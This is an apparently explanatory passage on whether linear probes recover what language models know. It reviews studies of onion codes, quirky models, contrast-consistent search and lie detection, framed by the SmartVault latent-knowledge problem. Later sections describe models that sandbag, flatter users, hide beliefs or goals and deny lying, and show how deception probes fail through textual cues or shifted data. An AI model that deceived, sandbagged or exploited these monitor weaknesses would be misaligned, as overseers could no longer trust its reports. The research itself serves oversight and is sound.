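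Their experiments on uncertainty come closer to showing a nonlinear code. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became more equally likely. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the text was certain. No line in the plane can separate the uncertain cases from the certain ones, which surround them. But a direction outside the plane might carry the same information. Engels and colleagues describe the weekday structure in GPT-2 as more like a cone, whose radius varies along a third direction. A linear probe could read the radius from the position along that direction. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the distance from the centre.

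### Onion representations

A network can also store several answers in the same direction at different sizes. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and that one coordinate holds h = x₁ + 0.4x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |

The sign of h gives x₁. But as h increases, x₂ alternates between −1 and +1, so no single threshold can read it. A reader that works in steps can recover x₂ by first finding x₁, then subtracting it from h and taking the sign of the result.

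In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found that small networks learn a code of this kind. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single activation. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order.

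The smallest networks gave each token a vector with the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and represented its position by the vector's magnitude. When the network had to repeat the sequence, the token with the largest magnitude dominated the activation, so the network produced that token first. It then received the token as its next input and removed it from the activation, which left the next token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

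They trained several probes to recover the sequence from the activation that the network had after reading it. The onion probe was one they designed to peel off tokens in the same way as the network:

| Coordinates | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The network with 64 coordinates must have used this activation, because it repeated 97% of sequences perfectly and had no other record of what it had read. To test how, the researchers added the difference between two tokens' vectors, scaled for a given position, and the network output the new token at that position 87% of the time. Swapping a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked.

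The network stores the whole sequence, but a linear probe hardly ever recovers it, which is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis. The probe's low scores are for whole sequences, so it may still be able to read individual tokens. The network's own output layer is linear and reads the largest one.

An MLP probe hardly ever recovers it either, so allowing one hidden layer would not have solved the problem. The onion probe does more computation than the linear and MLP probes, including a small MLP at every step, but it only recovers tokens that the network read and is about to repeat. Here the honest reporter has to follow the network's own multi-step procedure.

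Lack of space partly explains the code. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, and the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 coordinates. But how the network reads its memory also matters. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that didn't receive their own output back and so couldn't peel off the tokens. With 64 coordinates, these networks repeated the sequences just as well, and a linear probe recovered 89% of them.

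Csordás and colleagues don't know whether larger models trained on real tasks use such codes. Their own larger networks were linearly readable, but they suggest that language models could face similar pressure because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively small activations.

### A country on the food axis

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small text classifier. A language model turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network uses them to answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. The network is more than 95% accurate on every question. The puzzle is to find which answer a linear probe can't read from the 64 coordinates of the second layer, and work out how the network stores it.

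For seven of the questions, linear and MLP probes both have an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.487, which is no better than guessing, and the MLP probe has 0.987.

"Country" is not a combination of two other answers, unlike the colour of a disc in Othello. Among the XOR, AND and OR of every pair of other answers, the best match agrees with "country" on only 51.2% of texts. Texts that mention a country don't form a single cluster either, since assigning each text to the class with the nearer average is right 49.5% of the time. But they tend to have shorter activation vectors, and vector length alone gives an AUROC of 0.79.

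A probe that can also use squares and products of coordinates reaches 0.973, and nearly all of its success comes from one direction. This direction is close to the one that a linear probe uses for "food" (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.87). The network answers both questions from the same axis. The side of zero shows whether the text mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. With made-up round numbers, the code looks like this:

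| Food | Country | Position on the food axis |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 3 |
| yes | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | −1 |
| no | no | −3 |

A threshold at 0 answers the food question. No threshold answers the country question, because the two "yes" cases lie between the two "no" cases. But if x is the position on the axis, a later layer can compute

2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which is 1 if the text mentions a country and −1 if it doesn't. In the real network, the squared position on the food axis predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The four combinations of food and country are about equally common among the 1,500 texts, so the network isn't exploiting a correlation between them.

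This case meets both conditions. The later layers receive only this activation, and the network usually answers correctly about countries, so it must use the information. The linear probe fails completely. The layer has 64 coordinates for eight answers, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the code. However, BlueDot chose the network for a puzzle, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such codes. Training pressure can also make information unreadable to linear probes while a network still uses it.

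### Relations between people, places and things

These networks are small, and their tasks are artificial. To find out whether large language models store ordinary facts nonlinearly, researchers have studied relations, such as that between a musician and their instrument. In 2024, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a single linear map can get from a model's representation of the subject ("Miles Davis") to the object ("trumpet").

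Let s be the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. For subjects close to a particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the matrix of rates at which F changes with s. Averaging over several subjects gives one map, Ws + b, for the whole relation. If it also gives the right objects for other subjects, many nonlinear layers of the model amount to roughly one linear step for that relation. According to Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues found that this worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations.

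Merullo and colleagues wanted to know why relations differ so much. They fitted a map for each of 24 relations, using eight examples, and then used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of edits that succeeded, which they call causality, had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. Average causality exceeded 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the pairs reached this count early or late in training.

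A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. The model can produce many of these facts without having one good linear map for the relation. This gap is unusual. Only one other relation, between products and the companies that make them, had an accuracy far above its share of successful edits.

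The star example is weaker evidence against linear probes than it may seem. Merullo and colleagues computed their map from the model's rates of change on eight examples, rather than training it to predict constellations. The map also has to work for every star and constellation at once. A linear probe trained to answer "Is this star in Orion?" might succeed at the same layer. At the last layer, some linear map must succeed whenever the model gives the right answer, because the model's own output layer is linear. The result suggests that the model looks up rare facts nonlinearly, but a linear probe may still be able to read the answer afterwards.

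This pattern is still worrying for the restriction to linear probes, because the facts a guard most wants to learn from the SmartVault's predictor, such as a new method of theft, are also likely to be rare in its training data.

### Answers that decoders miss

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used function vectors to compare what decoders can read from a model with what researchers can make it do. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts that don't. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt.

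Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, which makes 72 cases. The simplest decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers. It counted as successful if the right token was among its top ten guesses more than 10% of the time at some layer. The tuned lens first rescales and shifts each coordinate. Nadaf also trained an MLP probe and compared it with a copy trained on shuffled labels:

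| Simplest decoder that succeeded | Cases |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The clearest of the five MLP cases was an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B giving the first letter of a word. The right answer was in the logit lens's top ten 8.1% of the time and in the MLP probe's top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the copy with shuffled labels. When the task was naming the colour of an object, the MLP probe scored 82% to 88%, but the copy did at least as well because a few common colours make up most of the answers.

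A linear probe trained on the task might have recovered some or all of the five answers, so these results don't show that all five required a nonlinear readout. Neither lens is such a probe. The logit lens has no training, and the tuned lens is trained to approximate the final activation, one coordinate at a time. A trained linear probe could combine all the coordinates in whatever way best predicts the answer.

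The five cases that no decoder could read are also hard to interpret. The decoders read the model's activations without the function vector, when the model may not have been doing the task at all. The logit lens at the last layer gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so if it fails there too, the model wasn't about to give the answer. There may have been no finished answer to find until the function vector caused the model to compute it. Some of the gap may also come from scoring. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, but checked the lenses only for the answer's first token in the next position.

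### How many features can a linear probe separate?

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some failures. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that the linear representation hypothesis often combines. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value:

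h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A network represents features linearly when its activation vector h is a sum of feature directions aᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's value zᵢ. The features are linearly accessible when a linear probe can recover each zᵢ from h. Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. If the probe for feature i has weights bᵢ, its score is zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) plus an interference term zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) for every other active feature j. When there are more features than coordinates in h, the probes can't avoid all interference.

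Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once, and that the total error must stay below ε. If the interference terms all have the same sign, each can be at most about ε/k. The overlap between random directions shrinks only with the square root of the number of coordinates, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many coordinates. Garg and colleagues prove that even the best arrangement of directions can't do much better than this:

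| Decoder | Coordinates needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, an older field. A nonlinear decoder can search for a small set of features that together account for the whole activation, so it can explain the interference instead of having to keep it small. The onion probe does something similar by subtracting each token before reading the next.

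For a million features with 20 active at once, the formulas give about 220 coordinates for a nonlinear decoder and between 1,400 and 5,500 for a linear one, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constants. The constants could be large, so these aren't estimates for a real network, and the growth rates matter more. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the coordinates a nonlinear decoder needs but roughly quadruples those a linear one needs. The lower bound for linear decoders also holds for yes-or-no features that the probe only has to classify, so adding a constant term and a threshold to the probe makes little difference.

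A network could therefore store all its features as directions and still leave many of them unreadable to linear probes. But the bounds apply to reading every feature correctly in every possible combination. A guard who asks about one diamond needs only one direction with little interference, and a network could store important features with less interference than others. The bounds show that nonlinear readers have an advantage in some range, but they don't show that language models are in that range.

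### When a linear probe fails

If a linear probe fails despite plenty of varied training examples, probably no direction at that layer separates the answers on inputs like those. In that case, a component that takes one weighted sum and applies a threshold couldn't use the answer at that layer. The information may still be present, as it is for "country" in the BlueDot network, and a later layer may make it linearly readable.

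Training an MLP probe as well doesn't settle whether a network uses a fact. For both black discs in Othello-GPT and countries in the BlueDot network, the linear probe does badly and the MLP probe is almost perfect. But the BlueDot network later outputs whether the text mentions a country, while Othello-GPT probably never computes whether a disc is black. Researchers had to look at what the rest of the network does with the activation to tell the two cases apart. In the smallest recurrent networks, both probes failed even though the networks encoded the sequence.

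The strong hypothesis is false for small networks, so the restriction to linear probes can exclude an honest reporter. The evidence against it is much weaker for large language models. None of these studies found a fact that a model demonstrably uses but that a linear probe trained on the whole activation couldn't read. Few looked for one directly, which is hard when nobody knows how the model represents the fact. If a linear probe on the SmartVault's predictor can't read whether the diamond is still there, the guard shouldn't conclude that the predictor lacks that information.

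## How well do linear probes recover what a language model knows?

Researchers can test whether a linear probe recovers what a language model knows by training the model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. If the probe still gives the right answers, it isn't just repeating the model's output. But the probe might be computing the answers itself, so the results also depend on what a probe could compute from the activations.

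### Models that err when "Bob" appears

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, when a "Bob" prompt asks whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the model is trained to answer yes whenever the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

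The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". They scored each probe by its AUROC for the true answers, relative to two other probes:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the true answers on prompts containing "Alice" and tested on new prompts of the same kind. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on prompts containing "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. It ran the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer added, and gave the probe the activations from both runs.

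Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answers. The training labels can't prevent this, because in prompts containing "Alice", the true answer is also the one the model is about to give. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, and restricting the probes to linear maps didn't remove it. Mallen and colleagues dealt with it by using the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well as at the best layer, measured on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

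### Questions harder than the training questions

Mallen and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" and tested them on the hardest quarter with "Bob". The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. The share varied a lot between tasks:

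| Question | When Bob's answer is yes | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | It is in the Eastern Hemisphere | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply another, or contradict it? | "Contradict" if the second sentence contains a word such as "not" | 86% |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high | 81% |
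| Is this the answer to a science question? | The accompanying text contains it | 40% |

For two other tasks, about capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close together that the share means little.

If a probe trained only on easy questions also succeeds on harder ones, that is evidence against the probe working out the answers itself. A probe that had memorised answers, or learned a shortcut that works only for easy questions, should fail on the hard ones. The probe also gains no computing power when questions get harder, so any extra steps or more obscure facts they need have to come from the network.

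This argument is weaker when the probe could have learned a general rule, like the one that predicts a cart's position at any constant speed. The addition task may allow such a rule. If the activation stores both numbers and the proposed total, a linear probe can subtract the two numbers from the total. If the wrong totals were always too high, a threshold just above zero would identify them, for large numbers as well as small ones. If some were too high and others too low, no single threshold would work, and the network would have to do more of the computation itself.

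The hemisphere task has a different weakness. Its difficulty depends on population, so the probe was trained on large cities and tested on small ones. The training labels don't include the small cities, but most countries lie entirely in one hemisphere. If the network represents each city's country, the probe could learn from the large cities which countries are in the north and use this to classify the small ones, even if the network doesn't represent their hemisphere.

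The questions about pairs of sentences are better evidence. Whether one sentence implies another depends on how the two relate, and a linear probe generally can't compute this from separate representations of each sentence. It could use a shortcut, such as treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, but Bob uses that shortcut too. The floor on this task was an AUROC of 0.65 and the ceiling was 0.97, so recovering 86% of the gap means reaching about 0.93. The model had probably done much of the comparison, even though it only needed to detect negation words to produce Bob's answer.

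None of these tasks was hard in the way factoring is. For several of them, the researchers based difficulty on how well Pythia, a family of fairly small language models, performed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network supplied facts and intermediate results that the labels didn't contain, but weaker evidence that it also carried out the last step to the answer.

### Clues in the text

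A linear probe can add up clues in the text, so some researchers have tested probes with those clues removed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML paper, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and bias. In many tests of such probes, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning openly mentions the behaviour. Filtering out these passages lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

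They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probe's AUROC was lower than in the unfiltered tests, falling from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging, where it was close to chance.

These results make it doubtful that such probes would detect a behaviour that the text doesn't mention. They don't show whether the model or the probe did the inference in the unfiltered tests. If a prompt tells a model to do badly, the model may represent that it is sandbagging, and the probe may only read that representation. The probe could equally have learned which phrases go with the label. The probe's low score on the specially trained models is ambiguous too, because a model can learn to do badly on some questions without representing that it is doing so.

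*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML, reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words, which shows that the probes depended heavily on vocabulary. But a probe with no information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe rated most harmless requests as more likely to be malicious than the malicious ones, so the altered requests still contained a strong pattern.

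A probe can also predict the label from the format of the question. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents different types of reasoning differently. They used 250 deductive questions, 250 inductive questions and 250 abductive questions (which ask for the best explanation), taking each type from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

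The probe could have done this without any information about reasoning, because the three benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and one offers two possible answers while the others offer four. A second probe identified the benchmark, also with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then used a linear fit to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted that prediction from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

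Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. But the subtraction would have had much the same effect if the model did represent types of reasoning. Suppose one coordinate averages 5 on deductive questions, 2 on inductive ones and −1 on abductive ones. Each type of question comes from its own benchmark, so a fit that includes the benchmark as a variable predicts these averages exactly. Subtracting them leaves an average of 0 for all three types, whatever the coordinate represents. They acknowledge that this step may remove a genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length. The 100% is not evidence that the model distinguishes types of reasoning, and the 33.5% is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

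They also pushed the activations from one type of reasoning towards another to see whether the model would then solve problems it had got wrong. Five of 20 random directions apparently worked at least as well. This test is more relevant to whether the model uses the direction, but it covered at most 15 problems.

Two other studies found that probes did well on one comparison and much less well on another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, but on questions about things from before the model's training cutoff, most of its advantage disappeared against a baseline that used only features of the prompt. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), probes trained to recognise valid reasoning were accurate on new examples of the same kind, but fell to chance or below on cases that fooled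 the model. These probes may still have read the model's judgement accurately. If the model takes a bad argument for a good one, an accurate readout of its judgement will also be wrong.

Keeping the probe the same and changing its input can measure the network's contribution. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study a different question, whether a step in a model's written reasoning can be left out without losing the right answer. An MLP classifier was at least 80% accurate on activations from the full text. Its accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 points when the model processed the step without the text before it, and classifiers of the same form did worse on representations such as word counts. The difference must come from the network's processing of the context. But the MLP took activations from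 every layer at once, and it may have combined them into a result that the network never computed.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels caused many of the problems in these studies, and nobody can label the cases that matter most in the SmartVault. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in activations without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", one of which must be true and the other false.

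As in logistic regression, a linear probe gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text, training minimises

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself it would accept a probe that always gives 0.5, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0. A probability of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" gives a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

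A probe could also reach a low loss by detecting whether the text ends in "yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "yes" texts from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "no" texts. The loss is also the same for a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks its exact opposite, so in their tests they chose whichever reading was more accurate.

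CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment for any general preference for one answer, and a linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested a case in which a model's output differs from what it may know. They started the prompts with questions and wrong answers, which lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

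Burns and colleagues expected few other features to behave as consistently as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. In one of their experiments, they asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair. A probe can ignore the review and give these probabilities:

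| Word added | p for "positive" | p for "negative" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. The probe appears to classify the review as negative whenever the word is "Banana". The same construction works for any other property, including one that is clearly not knowledge.

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can produce these probabilities. To do so, the probe has to respond to the XOR of the added word and the label "negative", which it can do only if the network makes that XOR linearly readable. A probe for truth similarly needs the XOR of the review's sentiment and the label. Only the XOR with sentiment is useful to a network that has to judge the statement, but both can be linearly readable, and a probe that uses either one can achieve a low loss.

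In practice, linear probes learned the random words. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews themselves fell to 50%. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding the main pattern in a set of activations, also picked up the added words.

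A more realistic version replaced the words with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned what Alice would think. These probes are close to a human simulator, since they give the answer a particular person would give. All of them were linear, so restricting readouts to linear probes didn't prevent this.

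Quirky models were difficult for CCS too. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on easy questions with "Alice", it recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions with "Bob". When they trained it on unlabelled questions of every kind, which a method without labels should allow, it recovered only 15%. CCS probes that did well on the training prompts seldom switched to Bob's answers, which was an advantage over probes trained with labels.

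### Linear and MLP probes on the same data

If linear probes were much less accurate than MLP probes, researchers might have to give up the restriction despite its other merits. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the AUROCs of linear and MLP probes for false answers differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve comparisons. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. MLP probes rarely did much better than linear probes and sometimes did far worse, probably because they overfitted a small number of examples.

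Changes in wording seem to affect linear and MLP probes about equally. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained both kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from false ones. Both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. They then added typos, negated the statements, translated them or rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. As the text became more surprising to the model, the AUROC fell at nearly the same rate for both probes, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46.

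Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the fall in scores wasn't just due to old probes failing on new wording. A probe that relied only on the words should adapt well to a consistent change such as a new word order, so the fall suggests that the network's own processing had contributed to the original scores. But it doesn't show whether the network had determined if the statements were true or had only identified the facts that the probe needed to do so.

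Other comparisons tested probes under various kinds of shift. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* used medical statements in four styles, from textbook prose to colloquial speech. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on quite different ones. Their nonlinear probe added products of pairs of coordinates instead of a hidden layer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on false statements in conversations and tested whether they could detect an AI agent secretly working on a second task. These are the AUROCs:

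| Study | Tested on | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* | Medical statements, average of four models | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Other kinds of lies, Mistral | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Other kinds of lies, Gemma | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Agents with a secret task, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Among the medical results, the largest difference was for clinical notes, where the linear probes averaged 0.704 and the MLP probes 0.743. The Kimi K3 result is the clearest case for a nonlinear probe, but on the other large models Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, all probe types scored within 0.05 of one another.

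We can learn little from these accuracy comparisons about whether the network or the probe did the inference. If the network has stored the answer along one direction, both probes can read it and should score about the same. But if the network has stored only a set of independent clues, a linear probe can already combine them optimally, so an MLP probe should again do little better. We should therefore expect a small difference whether the probes read a stored answer or do the inference themselves. A large advantage for the MLP probe would also be ambiguous, as it was for Othello-GPT and the BlueDot network.

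The choice of training examples can matter much more than the form of the probe. On Mistral, Moustafa and colleagues' linear probe averaged 0.47, which is no better than guessing. New linear probes averaged 0.93 when trained on half of each test collection and tested on the other half. The comparison isn't exact, because the new probes also used activations taken after a question about whether the last response was deceptive. Evidently some linear map could separate the lies from the honest answers, but training on the original examples produced the wrong one.

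In one collection, where models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the original linear probe scored only 0.13 to 0.14, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe for deception in general should not do this, so this one had probably learned some feature of its training examples that was reversed in the new ones.

The system prompt can matter even more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes for deception and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. Such a large effect suggests that the probes pick up whatever clues a prompt provides, rather than reading a single, clearly marked fact about whether the model is deceiving someone.

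*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies errors that a model's stated confidence doesn't reveal, gives a different reason to prefer a linear probe. A nonlinear classifier could be highly accurate without finding any direction that researchers can interpret. Preferring a linear probe is reasonable for further analysis, but its direction can also mix several clues.

### Lies that the text cannot reveal

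A question that nobody could answer from the text alone helps separate reading from inference. Researchers have created such questions by training models to hide something. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours. One model's hidden belief is that the user is female. It uses the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked.

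Cooney and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning to make sure that the models held these beliefs. They also surveyed earlier models of this type and found little evidence that most of them did. If a model has only learned to repeat a false sentence, it has no contrary belief for a probe to find, so the probe's failure is uninformative.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, which is 0.5 for guessing. When a prompt told the model to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the model's written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, their medians were between 0.50 and 0.65. There, an earlier linear probe was close to guessing, and a new probe trained on follow-up questions such as "Did you lie?" did best of the three. A prompt that tells the model to lie is itself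 a clue, which may have helped the detectors on the prompted lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on models from the same study. They trained their probes on more than 150,000 conversations, in which the text alone reveals whether a statement is false. They then tested the probes on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. Their largest probe, a small transformer, separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995.

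A probe can't do this through the kind of inference in the textual-evidence studies, because the text doesn't show whether the denial is true. It has to use information that comes from the models' different training. However, the probe might be detecting some other trace of that training, such as greater familiarity with the subject of the goal. The probe was also far from linear, so this result doesn't show that a linear probe would succeed.

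Linear probes did well on another of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, which used Chinese developers' models that sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the true and false answers in this test differ in wording, so a probe could have learned to recognise evasive or official-sounding language.

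The most direct evidence that a network had represented its hidden goal came from a method without a trained probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of their largest probe. The models usually still denied lying, but they gave a relatively higher probability to admitting it when they had lied. Because no probe was trained, the networks themselves must have computed this difference.

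## Would a richer fixed class of probes draw the line better?

An honest reporter sometimes has to do some computation, because people and networks can divide the world up differently. The direct translator, for example, has to work out where the diamond is from a record of what is at every position. Christiano and colleagues expect each variable a person uses to be some function of the predictor's variables, but these functions aren't all linear.

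### The diamond and the robber

Suppose the building has three cells. Cells 1 and 2 are in the vault, and cell 3 is outside it. The predictor isn't sure where anything is, so its activation holds a probability for each cell:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Robber | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The probability that the diamond is in the vault is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A linear probe can compute this with a weight of 1 on each of the two numbers. The probability that the diamond is in the same cell as the robber takes products. If the two positions are independent, it is

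0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.24

No linear probe on these six numbers can answer the second question. If the predictor placed the diamond and the robber each in cell 1 or cell 2 with certainty, the probe would have to compute whether two bits are equal, which is the negation of XOR. A polynomial of degree 2 can answer the question exactly because it can multiply pairs of coordinates. Answering either question only requires translating the predictor's variables into a person's terms, so a guard would have no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

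The network could make the second question linear by storing a probability for each of the nine pairs of cells, since the answer would then be the sum of three of them. But the number of probabilities to store grows exponentially with the number of variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Larger networks that had room for all 242 also kept the processes separate.

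*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found the same for simulated agents that react to each other, which is closer to a robber in a vault. A linear probe recovered the network's beliefs about each of two agents with an R² of at least 0.992. The network also used these separate beliefs to make its predictions. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implies.

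Such a network may never multiply the probabilities inside its layers, even to make predictions, because it can add their logarithms instead. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two logarithms. A language model's last layer outputs scores that are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so the final softmax can convert the sum into the product.

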